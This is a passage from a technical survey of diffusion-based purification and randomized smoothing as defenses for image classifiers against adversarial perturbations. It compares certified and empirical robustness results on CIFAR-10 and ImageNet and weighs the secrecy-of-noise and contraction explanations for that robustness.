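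The certificate holds against every perturbation shorter than R, whatever the attacker knows. No larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because for any longer perturbation, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that has the same p_A and p_B but fails. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the base classifier can include a diffusion model.

In practice nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure runs the base classifier on many noisy copies and counts the labels. It then uses a lower confidence limit for p_A, typically with a 0.1 percent chance of error, and abstains if that limit does not exceed one half.

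### Certificates with a diffusion denoiser

Most classifiers fail on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. They certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) placed an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier and trained neither. They chose the diffusion time at which σₜ matches the smoothing noise. At the same radius they certified 71.1 percent, 14 points more than the best earlier method. Their classifier was trained on more data than the earlier ones, which probably accounts for part of the gain. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, their off-the-shelf results were merely competitive with earlier smoothing methods up to a radius of 0.5.

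This success fits poorly with the idea that the benefit comes from resampling, because Carlini and colleagues ran the network only once and used its direct estimate of the clean image. That estimate approximates the average of the posterior and tends to look blurred. Full denoising with many random steps produced sharper images, but their classifier recognized them less well because the details sometimes belonged to another class. They suspect that each step destroys information about the original image by adding fresh noise.

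A further test suggests that the randomness is responsible, not the number of steps. At σ = 1.0, a Wide-ResNet classified denoised CIFAR-10 images with 35.8 percent accuracy when they came from the single-step estimate and 53.8 percent when they came from a deterministic sampler with 18 steps.

DensePure handles the randomness differently, by voting over many draws. Xiao and colleagues found that extra denoising steps lowered certified accuracy when each noisy image got a single draw, but raised it with voting. On ImageNet, voting reached 67.0 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, compared with 59.8 percent for the one-step method in their own run. This supports the posterior account as a prediction about many draws.

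In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found less of an advantage. They used five votes instead of 40, tested 250 ImageNet images and counted every correct image with a certificate of any size. At σ = 1.0, voting and the single-step method were nearly level at 61.6 and 62.0 percent. At σ = 1.5, voting raised DensePure's certified accuracy from 40.0 to 45.6 percent but lowered its clean accuracy from 58.0 to 55.2 percent. Their explanation, like the example with A and B, is that voting helps where the right label already leads and hurts on hard images where it does not. But the drop in clean accuracy is only seven images.

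Later work has mostly adapted the classifier to the denoiser. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, observed that some denoised training images no longer show their original class. Training a classifier on such images with their original labels is harmful, so they left out the images that the classifier no longer recognized. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 rose from 29.5 to 39.4 percent.

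Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied the error that remains after one-step denoising. The denoised output equals the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the network's estimate of it. They used gradient steps to find noise that makes this error especially misleading, then trained the classifier on the results.

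| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, one-step denoising | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 40 votes | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, adapted classifier | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, at the best noise level for each radius.*

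The rows come from different samples of test images and different classifiers, so small differences between them mean little. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures have a standard error of four to five points. These figures are the highest among the 2025 and 2026 results discussed here, but DensePure's 2022 figures are slightly higher at three of the five radii. Their gain over their own run of the one-step method with a fine-tuned classifier is more informative. It was 6 points at a radius of 0.5 and 7 points at 3.0. On CIFAR-10 they certified 54.6 percent at 0.75 and 46.6 percent at 1.0.

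The certificate does not depend on the posterior formula, because the two noise distributions overlap by the same amount whichever denoiser is used. A good denoiser improves the result by raising p_A, the share of noisy copies that get the right label. In these experiments, the robustness comes from the noise, and the diffusion model restores accuracy that would otherwise be lost to it.

### The price of a certificate

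Certifying a large radius requires showing that p_A is very close to 1, which takes many noise draws. Even if all 10,000 draws give the same label, the radius certified at 99.9 percent confidence is at most 3.2σ. Cohen and colleagues calculate that 4σ takes around 100,000 draws. Carlini and colleagues used that many on CIFAR-10, which takes about two minutes per picture at their throughput of 825 images per second.

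With 40 votes per draw and ten denoising steps per vote, DensePure runs the diffusion network 400 times per draw, so 10,000 draws would require four million runs. Returning a label without a certificate takes much less computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for 100 draws, although with that many draws their smoothed classifier abstained on 12 percent of images.

Critics also object to the remaining chance of error. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1 percent is too high for security-critical uses. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based pipelines on ImageNet, but reports that diffusion-based methods still certify more images there.

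More noise extends the radius and lowers accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show the trade-off for one-step denoising on CIFAR-10:

| Smoothing noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

*Certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noise draws per image.*

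A separate network therefore chooses the noise level for each image. An attacker could try to manipulate that choice, so the method smooths and certifies this network too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. On ImageNet, the method certifies 60.6 percent of images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0 percent at 1.0. These figures come from one system that covers all radii, whereas most published tables pick the best noise level separately for each radius.

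Even the best certificates cover only small perturbations. The usual per-pixel cap of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a Euclidean length of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues certify 8.8 percent of images at a radius of 1.75. Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure under the same cap and measured a robust accuracy of 70.6 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the certificate also has to cover perturbations that concentrate their length in a few pixels, which the cap forbids, and the measured accuracy only shows that a particular attack failed. On ImageNet, with 224 by 224 pixels, a cap of 4/255 allows a length of about 6.1, roughly twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table. Kassis and colleagues set certified defenses aside because imperceptible attacks can exceed the certified radius.

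The guarantee also applies only to the majority label over many noise draws. DiffPure classifies a single purified image, and the probability that one run gives the right label is only guaranteed to be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ). With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, an attacked image gets the right label in at least about 91 percent of runs if the perturbation has length 0.25. At the certified radius of 0.58, where the guarantee for the majority label ends, up to half of the runs may give the wrong label.

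## The account based on randomness that misleads the attacker

The guarantee from overlapping noise holds only if the attacker chooses a perturbation before the defense draws its noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) argues that this order explains most of the robustness of diffusion purification. According to the paper, purification removes little of the perturbation, and attacks fail mainly because the attacker cannot predict the noise and so optimizes the perturbation for draws other than the one the defense uses. If that is right, the defense should collapse once the attacker learns the noise.

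### The theorem when the noise is known

Once the attacker knows the noise ε, nothing random remains in forward noising. The process multiplies every image by the same factor and adds the same fixed pattern, and anyone who knows ε can undo both steps:

x = (x(t) − √(1 − α(t))·ε) / √α(t).

This map is invertible, so it leaves the KL divergence unchanged, just as rescaling alone does. Given ε, the divergence between the two noised distributions therefore equals KL(P‖Q) at every t < 1. This follows from the noising formula, but Liu and colleagues do not state it.

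For the example pixel at t = 0.1, an observer who knows the noise still has the original 2 nats and guesses right 84 percent of the time, compared with 0.015 nats and 53.5 percent for an observer who doesn't know it.

The proof in *LoRID* shows where the difference goes. There, the loss of divergence measures how differently one would guess the earlier image from the later one. For a known noisy image, guessing the original amounts to guessing the noise, so the same identity reads

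KL(P‖Q) = KL(pₜ‖qₜ) + E[ KL(p(ε | x(t)) ‖ q(ε | x(t))) ],

where the average E is over noised clean images. The last term is zero for an observer who already knows the noise. All of the contraction in Theorem 3.1 therefore comes from not knowing the draw.

The theorem also requires noise that is independent of the attacked image. An attacker who sees ε first can fit the perturbation to it, and then the theorem no longer applies.

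The same reasoning applies to denoising. A deterministic sampler is invertible in continuous time. A random sampler is also invertible if its noise is known and its steps are small enough, because each step then adds a small smooth correction and a known constant. When all the noise is known, the whole purifier therefore leaves the divergence unchanged.

### Random and deterministic denoising in DiffPure

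Nie and colleagues had already found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64 to 39.86 percent with a deterministic sampler, although its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02 to 90.79 percent. Both versions used the same forward noising up to t* = 0.1, so the divergence at t* was the same for any given set of attacked images. Nie and colleagues suggested that the deterministic version is easier to attack because it contains much less randomness.

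This comparison doesn't show which account is right, because random denoising also lowers the KL divergence further, while deterministic denoising does not. Randomness also doesn't guarantee robustness, since a third sampler, based on Langevin dynamics, adds noise at every step and reached only 38.54 percent. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the sampler using only the score at t = 0, which makes it less able to handle noisy or perturbed inputs.

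Liu and colleagues found much smaller gaps with other diffusion models and a different attack. One model scored 47.27 percent with random denoising and 42.19 percent without it, while a newer design scored 62.50 and 60.45 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with DiffPure's, but they suggest that a deterministic sampler need not lose 31 points as long as the attacker doesn't know the forward noise.

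### Telling the attacker the noise

To separate the accounts, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the same noise draws that the defense uses. This fixed-noise evaluation makes the defense deterministic. They used two samplers on CIFAR-10. DDPM draws noise once in the forward process and again at every denoising step, while DDIM draws noise only in the forward process.

If forward noise washes out the perturbation, it should do so whether or not the attacker knows the noise values. DDPM and DDIM should both keep most of their robustness when the attacker learns the forward noise, and learning the reverse noise should make little difference. If robustness instead depends on the attacker not knowing the noise, DDIM should lose most of its robustness once the attacker learns the forward noise, its only source of randomness, while DDPM should do so only when the attacker knows both the forward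 and reverse noise.

The attack took 20 gradient steps with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 on the first 1,024 test images. When the noise stayed secret, the attacker averaged each gradient over 10 runs.

| What the attacker knows besides the networks | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 47.27 | 42.19 |
| Forward noise | 45.41 | almost no robustness left |
| Reverse noise | 35.25 | (no reverse noise) |
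| Both | 16.80 | (same as forward noise) |

*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.*

The results fit the secrecy account. DDPM loses 1.9 points, or about 19 images, when the attacker knows the forward noise, and 12 points when the attacker knows the reverse noise. It loses 30.5 points when the attacker knows both, far more than the two separate losses combined. When only one source of randomness is revealed, the other apparently makes up for much of it.

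This is strong evidence against the informal picture, in which the noise physically destroys the perturbation, but weaker evidence against the theorem. Once the attacker knows the forward noise, forward noising no longer reduces the divergence. With DDIM nothing else reduces it, but with DDPM the secret noise added during denoising still does. A careful version of the wash-out argument would therefore have predicted the same pattern. But it also implies that the perturbation remains recoverable and that the protection lasts only while the noise stays secret.

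Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could strengthen purification separately from randomness. They took perturbations designed to mislead a classifier, reshaped them to resemble Gaussian noise, and fine-tuned the diffusion model to remove them. Under the same attack, robust accuracy rose from 47.27 to 51.46 percent for DDPM and from 55.96 to 62.11 percent for DiffPure. It also rose in the fixed-noise tests, as it should if the denoiser had become better at removing perturbations. Fine-tuning on clean images did not improve robust accuracy.

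Adding randomness through an extra noisy correction at each denoising step also raised DiffPure's robust accuracy, to 59.77 percent, but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.26 to 85.25 percent. With both changes, robust accuracy reached 65.23 percent. The gains are modest, but the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which supports the idea of two separate sources of robustness.

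### Why averaging does not replace the missing noise

Expectation over transformation is meant to solve the attacker's problem with randomness, and it does help. For DDPM, averaging gradients over 10 runs instead of using one lowered robust accuracy from 60.25 to 47.27 percent. A longer attack, with 200 steps and 20 runs per step, lowered it to 41.02 percent. Liu and colleagues also found that the averaged gradient became more similar to the fixed-noise gradient as they added runs, but by less each time.

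They plotted the classifier's error along both attack directions for 128 images. It rose steeply in the fixed-noise direction and only moderately in the averaged one. Adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, tend to have a fairly flat error surface in every direction.

In another test, the attacker knew 128 possible sets of noise and averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the error much less than one made for a single known set. Liu and colleagues conclude that no direction works well against every set of noise. But this attack used a single gradient step, and more steps might have found a perturbation that worked better across the sets.

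Liu and Wei (2025), whose first author is a different Liu, measured the mismatch in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. Their own fixed-noise tests gave a similar result to those of Liu and colleagues:

| Test | Clean accuracy, fresh noise | Clean accuracy, fixed noise | Robust accuracy, fresh noise | Robust accuracy, averaged attack | Robust accuracy, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
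| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, budget 4/255 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

*All figures are percentages. In the columns for fresh noise and the averaged attack, the defense draws noise that the attacker does not know.*

Fixing the noise hardly changes clean accuracy, so the purifier works as well as before. On ImageNet, the attack saved computation by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, rather than computing gradients through it. An attack with exact gradients might lower the 29.5 percent figure.

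Liu and Wei compare averaging to a transfer attack, in which an attacker optimizes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. The averaged gradient belongs to the average of all possible noise draws, but the defense labels the image using only one. They found that perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack they could find for the actual draw to 0.17, which means the two directions are about 80 degrees apart.

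More runs would probably not close the gap. If the best attacks for any two draws have a correlation of 0.08, even an average of infinitely many attacks has a correlation of only √0.08, or about 0.28, with the best attack for a new draw. This calculation is rough, because attacking the average over draws differs from averaging the attacks on each draw, but it explains why extra runs bring diminishing returns.

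### A cap-shaped region of successful attacks

Liu and Wei propose a geometric model to explain why such weak alignment protects an image. They fix the noise, so that the purifier and classifier together form one deterministic function. They then consider all perturbations of length r, which form a sphere around the clean image.

The model assumes that there is one adversarial direction along which the classifier's output changes quickly, while directions at right angles to it have almost no effect. It also assumes that an attacker who moves along the adversarial direction crosses the decision boundary once, at a distance γ no greater than r. A perturbation then succeeds exactly when its component along the adversarial direction exceeds γ. If its correlation with that direction is ρ, the condition is

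ρ · r > γ.

The perturbations that satisfy this condition form a cap on the sphere, centered on the adversarial direction. If γ is half of r, the cap contains every direction within 60 degrees of its center. An averaged attack with a correlation of 0.17 falls 20 degrees outside this cap. It succeeds only if the boundary is closer than 0.17 times r, so it is about as effective as a perfectly aimed attack one sixth as long.

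Liu and Wei tested the model on a CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier. For each of 1,000 images, they rotated a perturbation of constant length from each of 100 random directions toward the adversarial one. Under the model, accuracy should drop suddenly at the edge of the cap. Accuracy typically fell from 75 to 25 percent while the mixing weight between the two directions changed by only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were mostly images so close to the decision boundary that random perturbations could already change their labels.

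The evidence is weaker for the defended classifier. The extra robustness from secret noise decreased as the correlation with the fixed-noise attack increased, as the model predicts. But every attack without knowledge of the noise had a correlation of about 0.2 or less, and the only other data point was the fixed-noise attack itself, with a correlation of 1. The model also simplifies the boundary. Liu and Wei found that the boundary is slightly curved, and an image may have several caps.

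### Does denoising undo the protection?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection to random defenses in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They argue that random preprocessing protects a classifier only to the extent that it makes the classifier's output vary. A classifier F is invariant to a random transformation T if F(T(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw. In that case the transformation changes no labels, so an attack on the original classifier works just as well on the defended one. But a defender needs the classifier to recognize transformed images, and training it to do so makes it more invariant.

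Gao and colleagues' example has two equally common classes, with values drawn from Gaussians with means −1 and +1 and variance 1. The attacker can shift a value by up to 1, and the undefended classifier uses a threshold of zero. The defense adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance 1, adjusts the threshold to the new average, and takes a majority vote over many draws. They measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that remain correctly classified under attack. The last column below gives the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, which follows from the same formulas.

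| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Random noise added | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Threshold adjusted | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

*All figures are percentages.*

By their measure, noise first raises robustness, and restoring clean accuracy then removes the gain. The last column doesn't change, so the apparent gain comes entirely from misclassifying more unattacked inputs. That column stays at exactly 50 percent only because the attacker's budget equals the distance from each mean to the threshold, but the example shows how easily errors can be mistaken for robustness.

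Experiments with real classifiers showed a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.25, training on noisy images raised clean accuracy from 14.7 to 77.9 percent, but it also raised the success rate of an attack aimed at one chosen label from 1.1 to 29.5 percent. The classifier not trained on noisy images resisted the attack better, but this was of little use because its clean accuracy was so low.

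The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* applies the argument to DiffPure. Forward noising makes the classifier's output vary, and denoising restores the invariance. The authors expect that with perfect denoising, DiffPure would be no more robust than the original classifier. They didn't test this because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

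The argument's weak point is its definition of a "perfect" purifier. It needs invariance on attacked images as well as clean ones, so the purifier would have to preserve the wrong label of an attacked image. An exact denoiser draws from the posterior over clean images and can treat a clean image and its attacked version differently. Gao and colleagues mention an exception of this kind, a defense whose output varies only on adversarial inputs. Their argument therefore shows that accuracy on clean images is no evidence of robustness, but it doesn't prove that denoising removes all protection.

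### Secret noise in actual use

Software usually generates noise from a starting number called the seed. An attacker who knows the seed and the state of the generator can reproduce every draw, and Liu and colleagues cite this as a realistic case for fixed-noise evaluation. But if the defender keeps the seed secret or uses fresh, unpredictable seeds, the attacker has to choose a perturbation before knowing the noise.

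The two situations correspond to different quantities. Let c(d, ε) be 1 if the defense labels an image correctly with perturbation d and noise ε, and 0 otherwise. Then

E_ε[ min_d c(d, ε) ] ≤ min_d E_ε[ c(d, ε) ].

On the left, the attacker chooses d after seeing the noise, as in a fixed-noise evaluation. On the right, the attacker must choose one perturbation without seeing the noise. Suppose there are two equally likely noise draws, and each has a successful perturbation that fails against the other draw. A fixed-noise evaluation then gives a robust accuracy of zero, while an attacker with a single submission succeeds only half the time, even with unlimited computing power.

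Fixed-noise tests can therefore understate how well the defense protects in use. For DDPM, robustness with secret noise is at most about 41 percent, because an averaged attack has already reduced it to that level. The fixed-noise result of 16.8 percent is only a rough lower bound, because a gradient attack may miss the worst perturbation.

Liu and Wei call only the fixed-noise part genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, where a defense makes gradients misleading without removing the images that fool it. That label is too strong if no single perturbation works against most noise draws. In that case, the averaged gradient is the right one for the attacker's task, and the task itself is harder. Keeping the noise secret still protects less than removing the perturbation, because an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time.

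Certificates also depend on noise that the attacker cannot predict. Guarantees based on overlapping noise compare distributions of labels, which exist only when the noise is random. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) also derives such guarantees from the data-processing inequality. Randomized smoothing certifies the majority label over all possible draws, which an attacker cannot change by knowing particular draws, but the defense has to estimate that label from a finite sample. An attacker who knew the sample in advance could fit a perturbation to it, and the stated error probability would no longer hold.

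*Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies purification with an older type of generative model, proposes judging every random defense by its average output over the noise. That average is a deterministic classifier that does not rely on one known draw, and attacker and defender can both approximate it with enough runs. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that deterministic versions of the random defenses it examined were no less robust. That finding need not contradict the collapse under fixed noise, because the result depends on how one removes the randomness.

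In their plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues also accept that randomness hinders attackers who can only query a model, and only a few times. Apart from the certificates of randomized smoothing, they found no evidence that randomness works against attackers with full access to the model.

Secrecy cannot explain all of the robustness. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the classifier without a purifier classified none of the attacked images correctly. With the purifier, it still classified 16.8 percent correctly when the attacker knew all the noise, and Liu and Wei measured 23.7 percent in their version of the test. They trace the remaining robustness to the denoising process, which shrinks small differences between images even when its noise is fixed.

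## The account based on contraction during denoising

Liu and Wei found that purification, on average, moves an attacked image further from the clean original, which conflicts with Nie and colleagues' description of purification as recovering the clean image. Liu and Wei instead attribute the protection that remains in a fixed-noise evaluation to contraction. For a given noise draw, denoising maps all the images in a small neighborhood to nearly the same output, so a clean image and its attacked version come out almost identical, even though both have moved away from the original.

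### Distance from the original image

Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images within the usual cap of 8/255 and purified them in three ways, all with the same diffusion model. DDPM and DDIM each started with 100 steps of forward noising. A denoising-only version skipped these steps and fed the attacked image straight into DDPM's denoising. The table gives the Euclidean distance to the clean image, with pixel values from 0 to 1 throughout this section. It also gives the structural similarity, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

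| Purifier | Distance before | Distance after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 | 3.641 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Denoising only | 1.149 | 3.078 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

On ImageNet, purification increased the images' distance to the originals from 3.5 to 17.7. The attack has little to do with this increase, since random noise of the same size gave nearly the same result on CIFAR-10, where the distance grew from 1.00 to 3.60. Purification brought the images slightly closer to the originals, from 4.02 to 3.82, only when the random noise was four times as large.

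These measurements rule out the idea that purification works by undoing the perturbation pixel by pixel. They don't contradict the resampling account, in which the original is only one of the clean images that denoising can return. They also don't affect Theorem 3.1, since it concerns populations.

Liu and Wei compared sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures differences in the means and covariances of features extracted by a neural network. Purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images, as expected from the wash-out argument, but a lower FID did not reliably accompany higher robustness. In the denoising-only version, the FID rose from 0.150 with 20 steps to 0.201 with 150 steps, while robust accuracy with fixed noise rose from 3.5 to 43.0 percent. Distances between the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, predicted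 robustness no better. With DDPM, purification with up to 50 steps brought attacked images closer to their originals, but purification with 100 or 150 steps moved them further away, even though robust accuracy was highest at those settings.

FID is a poor stand-in for the divergence in the theorem, though. It summarizes each population by a mean and a covariance. Here it compares purified attacked images with unpurified clean images, so it also counts the changes the purifier makes to every image, attacked or not. A purifier could have a bad FID even if its outputs for clean and attacked images were practically the same.

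### The compression rate

To separate the shift that all images undergo from the fate of the perturbation, Liu and Wei fix the noise ξ, which makes the purifier a deterministic function f_ξ. For a clean image x₀ and a small perturbation η,

f_ξ(x₀ + η) ≈ f_ξ(x₀) + J·η.

The first term is the purified clean image, which they call the anchor point. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel, and it determines what is left of the perturbation. The compression rate is the length of the remainder divided by the original length:

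CR(η) = ‖f_ξ(x₀ + η) − f_ξ(x₀)‖ / ‖η‖.

A rate of 1 means the perturbation keeps its size, and a rate of 0.2 means it shrinks to a fifth of its size. Averaging the rate over random perturbations requires only running the purifier, without computing gradients. For DDPM with 100 steps, the average was 0.231 for perturbations as large as the attack budget, 0.230 for those a quarter of that size and 0.268 for those four times as large. The linear approximation therefore works well for perturbations up to the size of the attack budget.

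Another experiment compared the effect of differences between inputs with that of the purifier's own randomness. Random perturbations formed a neighborhood with a radius of 1.004 around a clean image. Purification shrank the radius to 0.241 when the noise was fixed, but increased it to 3.282 when the purifier drew new noise each time. In terms of variance, the purifier's randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between inputs did. The direction in which purification moved an image also depended mostly on the noise. These directions had a correlation of 0.93 for perturbed versions of one image under the same noise draw, but only 0.22 for different draws on the same image. Each draw therefore shrinks the neighborhood and moves it to a different place.

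Contraction can protect the classifier even though, by itself, it destroys no information. A purifier with known noise is invertible, so it leaves the KL divergence between clean and attacked images unchanged. Magnifying the purified images around their anchor points would make clean and attacked ones as easy to tell apart as before. But the classifier doesn't magnify its inputs, so a perturbation that is too small for it to react to does no harm. The KL divergence doesn't measure this protection because it doesn't depend on scale.

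### From contraction to robust accuracy

Every correctly classified image has a margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. If the purifier shrinks perturbations to 0.231 of their size, an attack of eight steps on the 255-step pixel scale is only about 1.8 steps when it reaches the classifier. Robust accuracy with fixed noise should then be roughly the share of images whose margin exceeds 1.8 steps. This share depends on the classifier, and measuring it doesn't require attacking the purifier.

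Liu and Wei estimated the margins by a binary search over attack sizes. On clean images, 45.3 percent of the margins exceeded 1.6 steps but only 10.2 percent exceeded 2.2 steps. With so many margins in this narrow range, small differences in the compression rate should lead to large differences in robustness, and they did:

| Compression rate | Robust accuracy | Purifier | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
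| 0.177 | 43.0 | Denoising only | 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9 | Denoising only | 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3 | DDPM | 150 |
| 0.231 | 23.7 | DDPM | 100 |
| 0.241 | 15.6 | DDIM | 150 |
| 0.248 | 18.5 | Denoising only | 50 |
| 0.281 | 10.9 | DDIM | 100 |
| 0.299 | 8.6 | DDPM | 50 |
| 0.355 | 3.5 | Denoising only | 20 |
| 0.364 | 2.2 | DDIM | 50 |
| 0.420 | 1.0 | DDPM | 20 |
| 0.461 | 0.6 | Denoising only | 10 |
| 0.499 | 0.4 | DDIM | 20 |
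| 0.552 | 0.1 | DDPM | 10 |
| 0.641 | 0.1 | DDIM | 10 |

*Results on CIFAR-10 with fixed noise, from the strongest contraction to the weakest. Robust accuracy is in percent.*

The three purifiers follow nearly the same S-shaped curve. DDPM with 150 steps and the denoising-only version with 100 steps have nearly equal compression rates (0.201 and 0.195) and robust accuracies (35.3 and 34.9 percent). Extending the curve to a compression rate of zero, where the perturbation vanishes completely, gives a value close to the clean accuracy.

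A stricter test is to predict robust accuracy from the compression rate and the margins alone. With margins measured around the anchor points, the predictions for 100 steps were 26.0 percent for DDPM (23.7 percent under actual attack), 40.9 percent for denoising only (34.9 percent) and 10.6 percent for DDIM (10.9 percent). This is good agreement for a method that never attacks the purifier, although the denoising-only prediction was six points too high. The evidence is limited to one diffusion model, one classifier and 1,000 test images.

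The account is less accurate on ImageNet. Liu and Wei measured a compression rate of 0.147 for DDPM, which predicts a robust accuracy of 42.2 percent. They left testing this prediction to future work because an attack with exact gradients required too much compute. However, their fixed-noise attack, which needs less compute, had already reduced robust accuracy to 29.5 percent on what appears to be the same purifier, and a stronger attack could only reduce it further. The prediction therefore seems to be at least 12 points too high. A likely reason is that the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker can look for the ones that shrink least.

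### Which perturbations shrink

The simplest case shows how uneven the contraction can be. Suppose that clean images vary along some direction in pixel space according to a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, which gives the familiar score −(x − m)/v. If two images both take a step of size h along the score, the difference between them is multiplied by

1 − h/v.

Adding the same noise to both images doesn't change the difference between them. Denoising then multiplies that difference, in each direction, by a factor that depends on v, which measures how much clean images vary in that direction. The factor is much smaller than 1 if v is small and close to 1 if v is large, so denoising shrinks the difference mainly in directions where clean images hardly vary.

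For Gaussian images and an exact score, one can work out the effect of the whole purification. Forward noising multiplies the difference by √α(t). Random denoising with fixed noise then multiplies it by √α(t)·v/(α(t)v + 1 − α(t)), the same factor that relates a noisy value to the average clean value behind it. The product is

v / (v + σₜ²).

For the single pixel in the earlier example, this formula gives the narrowing of the gap from 0.06 to 0.0005. A deterministic sampler contracts less, by only the square root of this factor:

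| Standard deviation of clean images along a direction | Left after random denoising | Left after deterministic denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 51% |
| 0.17 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 99% | 99.6% |

*Remaining share of a perturbation at t = 0.1, where σₜ is 0.17 for pixel values from 0 to 1.*

The samplers differ because random denoising follows the full score, while the deterministic version follows only half of it. This agrees with the weaker contraction that Liu and Wei measured for DDIM. The stronger pull in random denoising compensates for the fresh noise. It remains when the attacker knows that noise, so the advantage it gives random denoising does not depend on secrecy.

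Natural images seem to vary substantially in only a few directions. Liu and Wei cite estimates of about 30 independent directions for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10, and about 45 for ImageNet. They call these directions on-manifold and the others off-manifold. A random perturbation is almost entirely off-manifold, so it shrinks a lot.

Suppose that 40 of the 3,072 directions have a standard deviation of 2 and the rest have 0.03. Stochastic denoising then shrinks a random perturbation to about 12 percent of its length, but a perturbation that lies entirely within the 40 wide directions keeps 99 percent of its length. An attacker would still have to find a perturbation in those directions that changes the label within the budget, and the average contraction doesn't measure how hard that is.

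Real images are not Gaussian, and the score changes from place to place. Liu and Wei show that the average contraction in a denoising step in this case depends on the divergence of the score, the sum of each score component's derivative with respect to its own pixel. When the divergence is negative, the score vectors converge and nearby images move closer together.

Random perturbations tracked through the denoising process shrank at the fast off-manifold rate at first, then at the slow on-manifold rate once most of the off-manifold part had gone. The details differed from the Gaussian prediction, so the Gaussian case explains the overall pattern better than the exact numbers.

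### What forward noising contributes

With fixed noise, forward noising shrinks the difference between a clean image and its attacked version only by a factor of √α(t), which is about 0.95 after 100 steps. Liu and Wei give about 0.90, which is α(t) without the square root. Both values are far above 0.3, the rate at which they see robustness begin to rise noticeably. Nearly all the contraction therefore happens during denoising.

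With 100 steps, leaving out forward noising raised robust accuracy from 23.7 percent for full DDPM to 34.9 percent, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 85.5 to 87.2 percent. The Gaussian case does not explain this, because there the added noise only shifts both images and does not affect how strongly denoising contracts. The explanation must lie in how the learned score changes across the image space. The network may smooth away some of the detail in an unnoised image as if it were noise, and remove the perturbation with it.

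Forward noising could still be useful in practice despite this result, since a fixed-noise test doesn't measure the benefit of hiding the noise from the attacker. But keeping only the denoising noise secret may be enough, because DDPM lost little robustness when Liu and colleagues revealed only the forward noise. Testing the denoising-only version against an attacker who doesn't know its noise would help show whether forward noising is needed.

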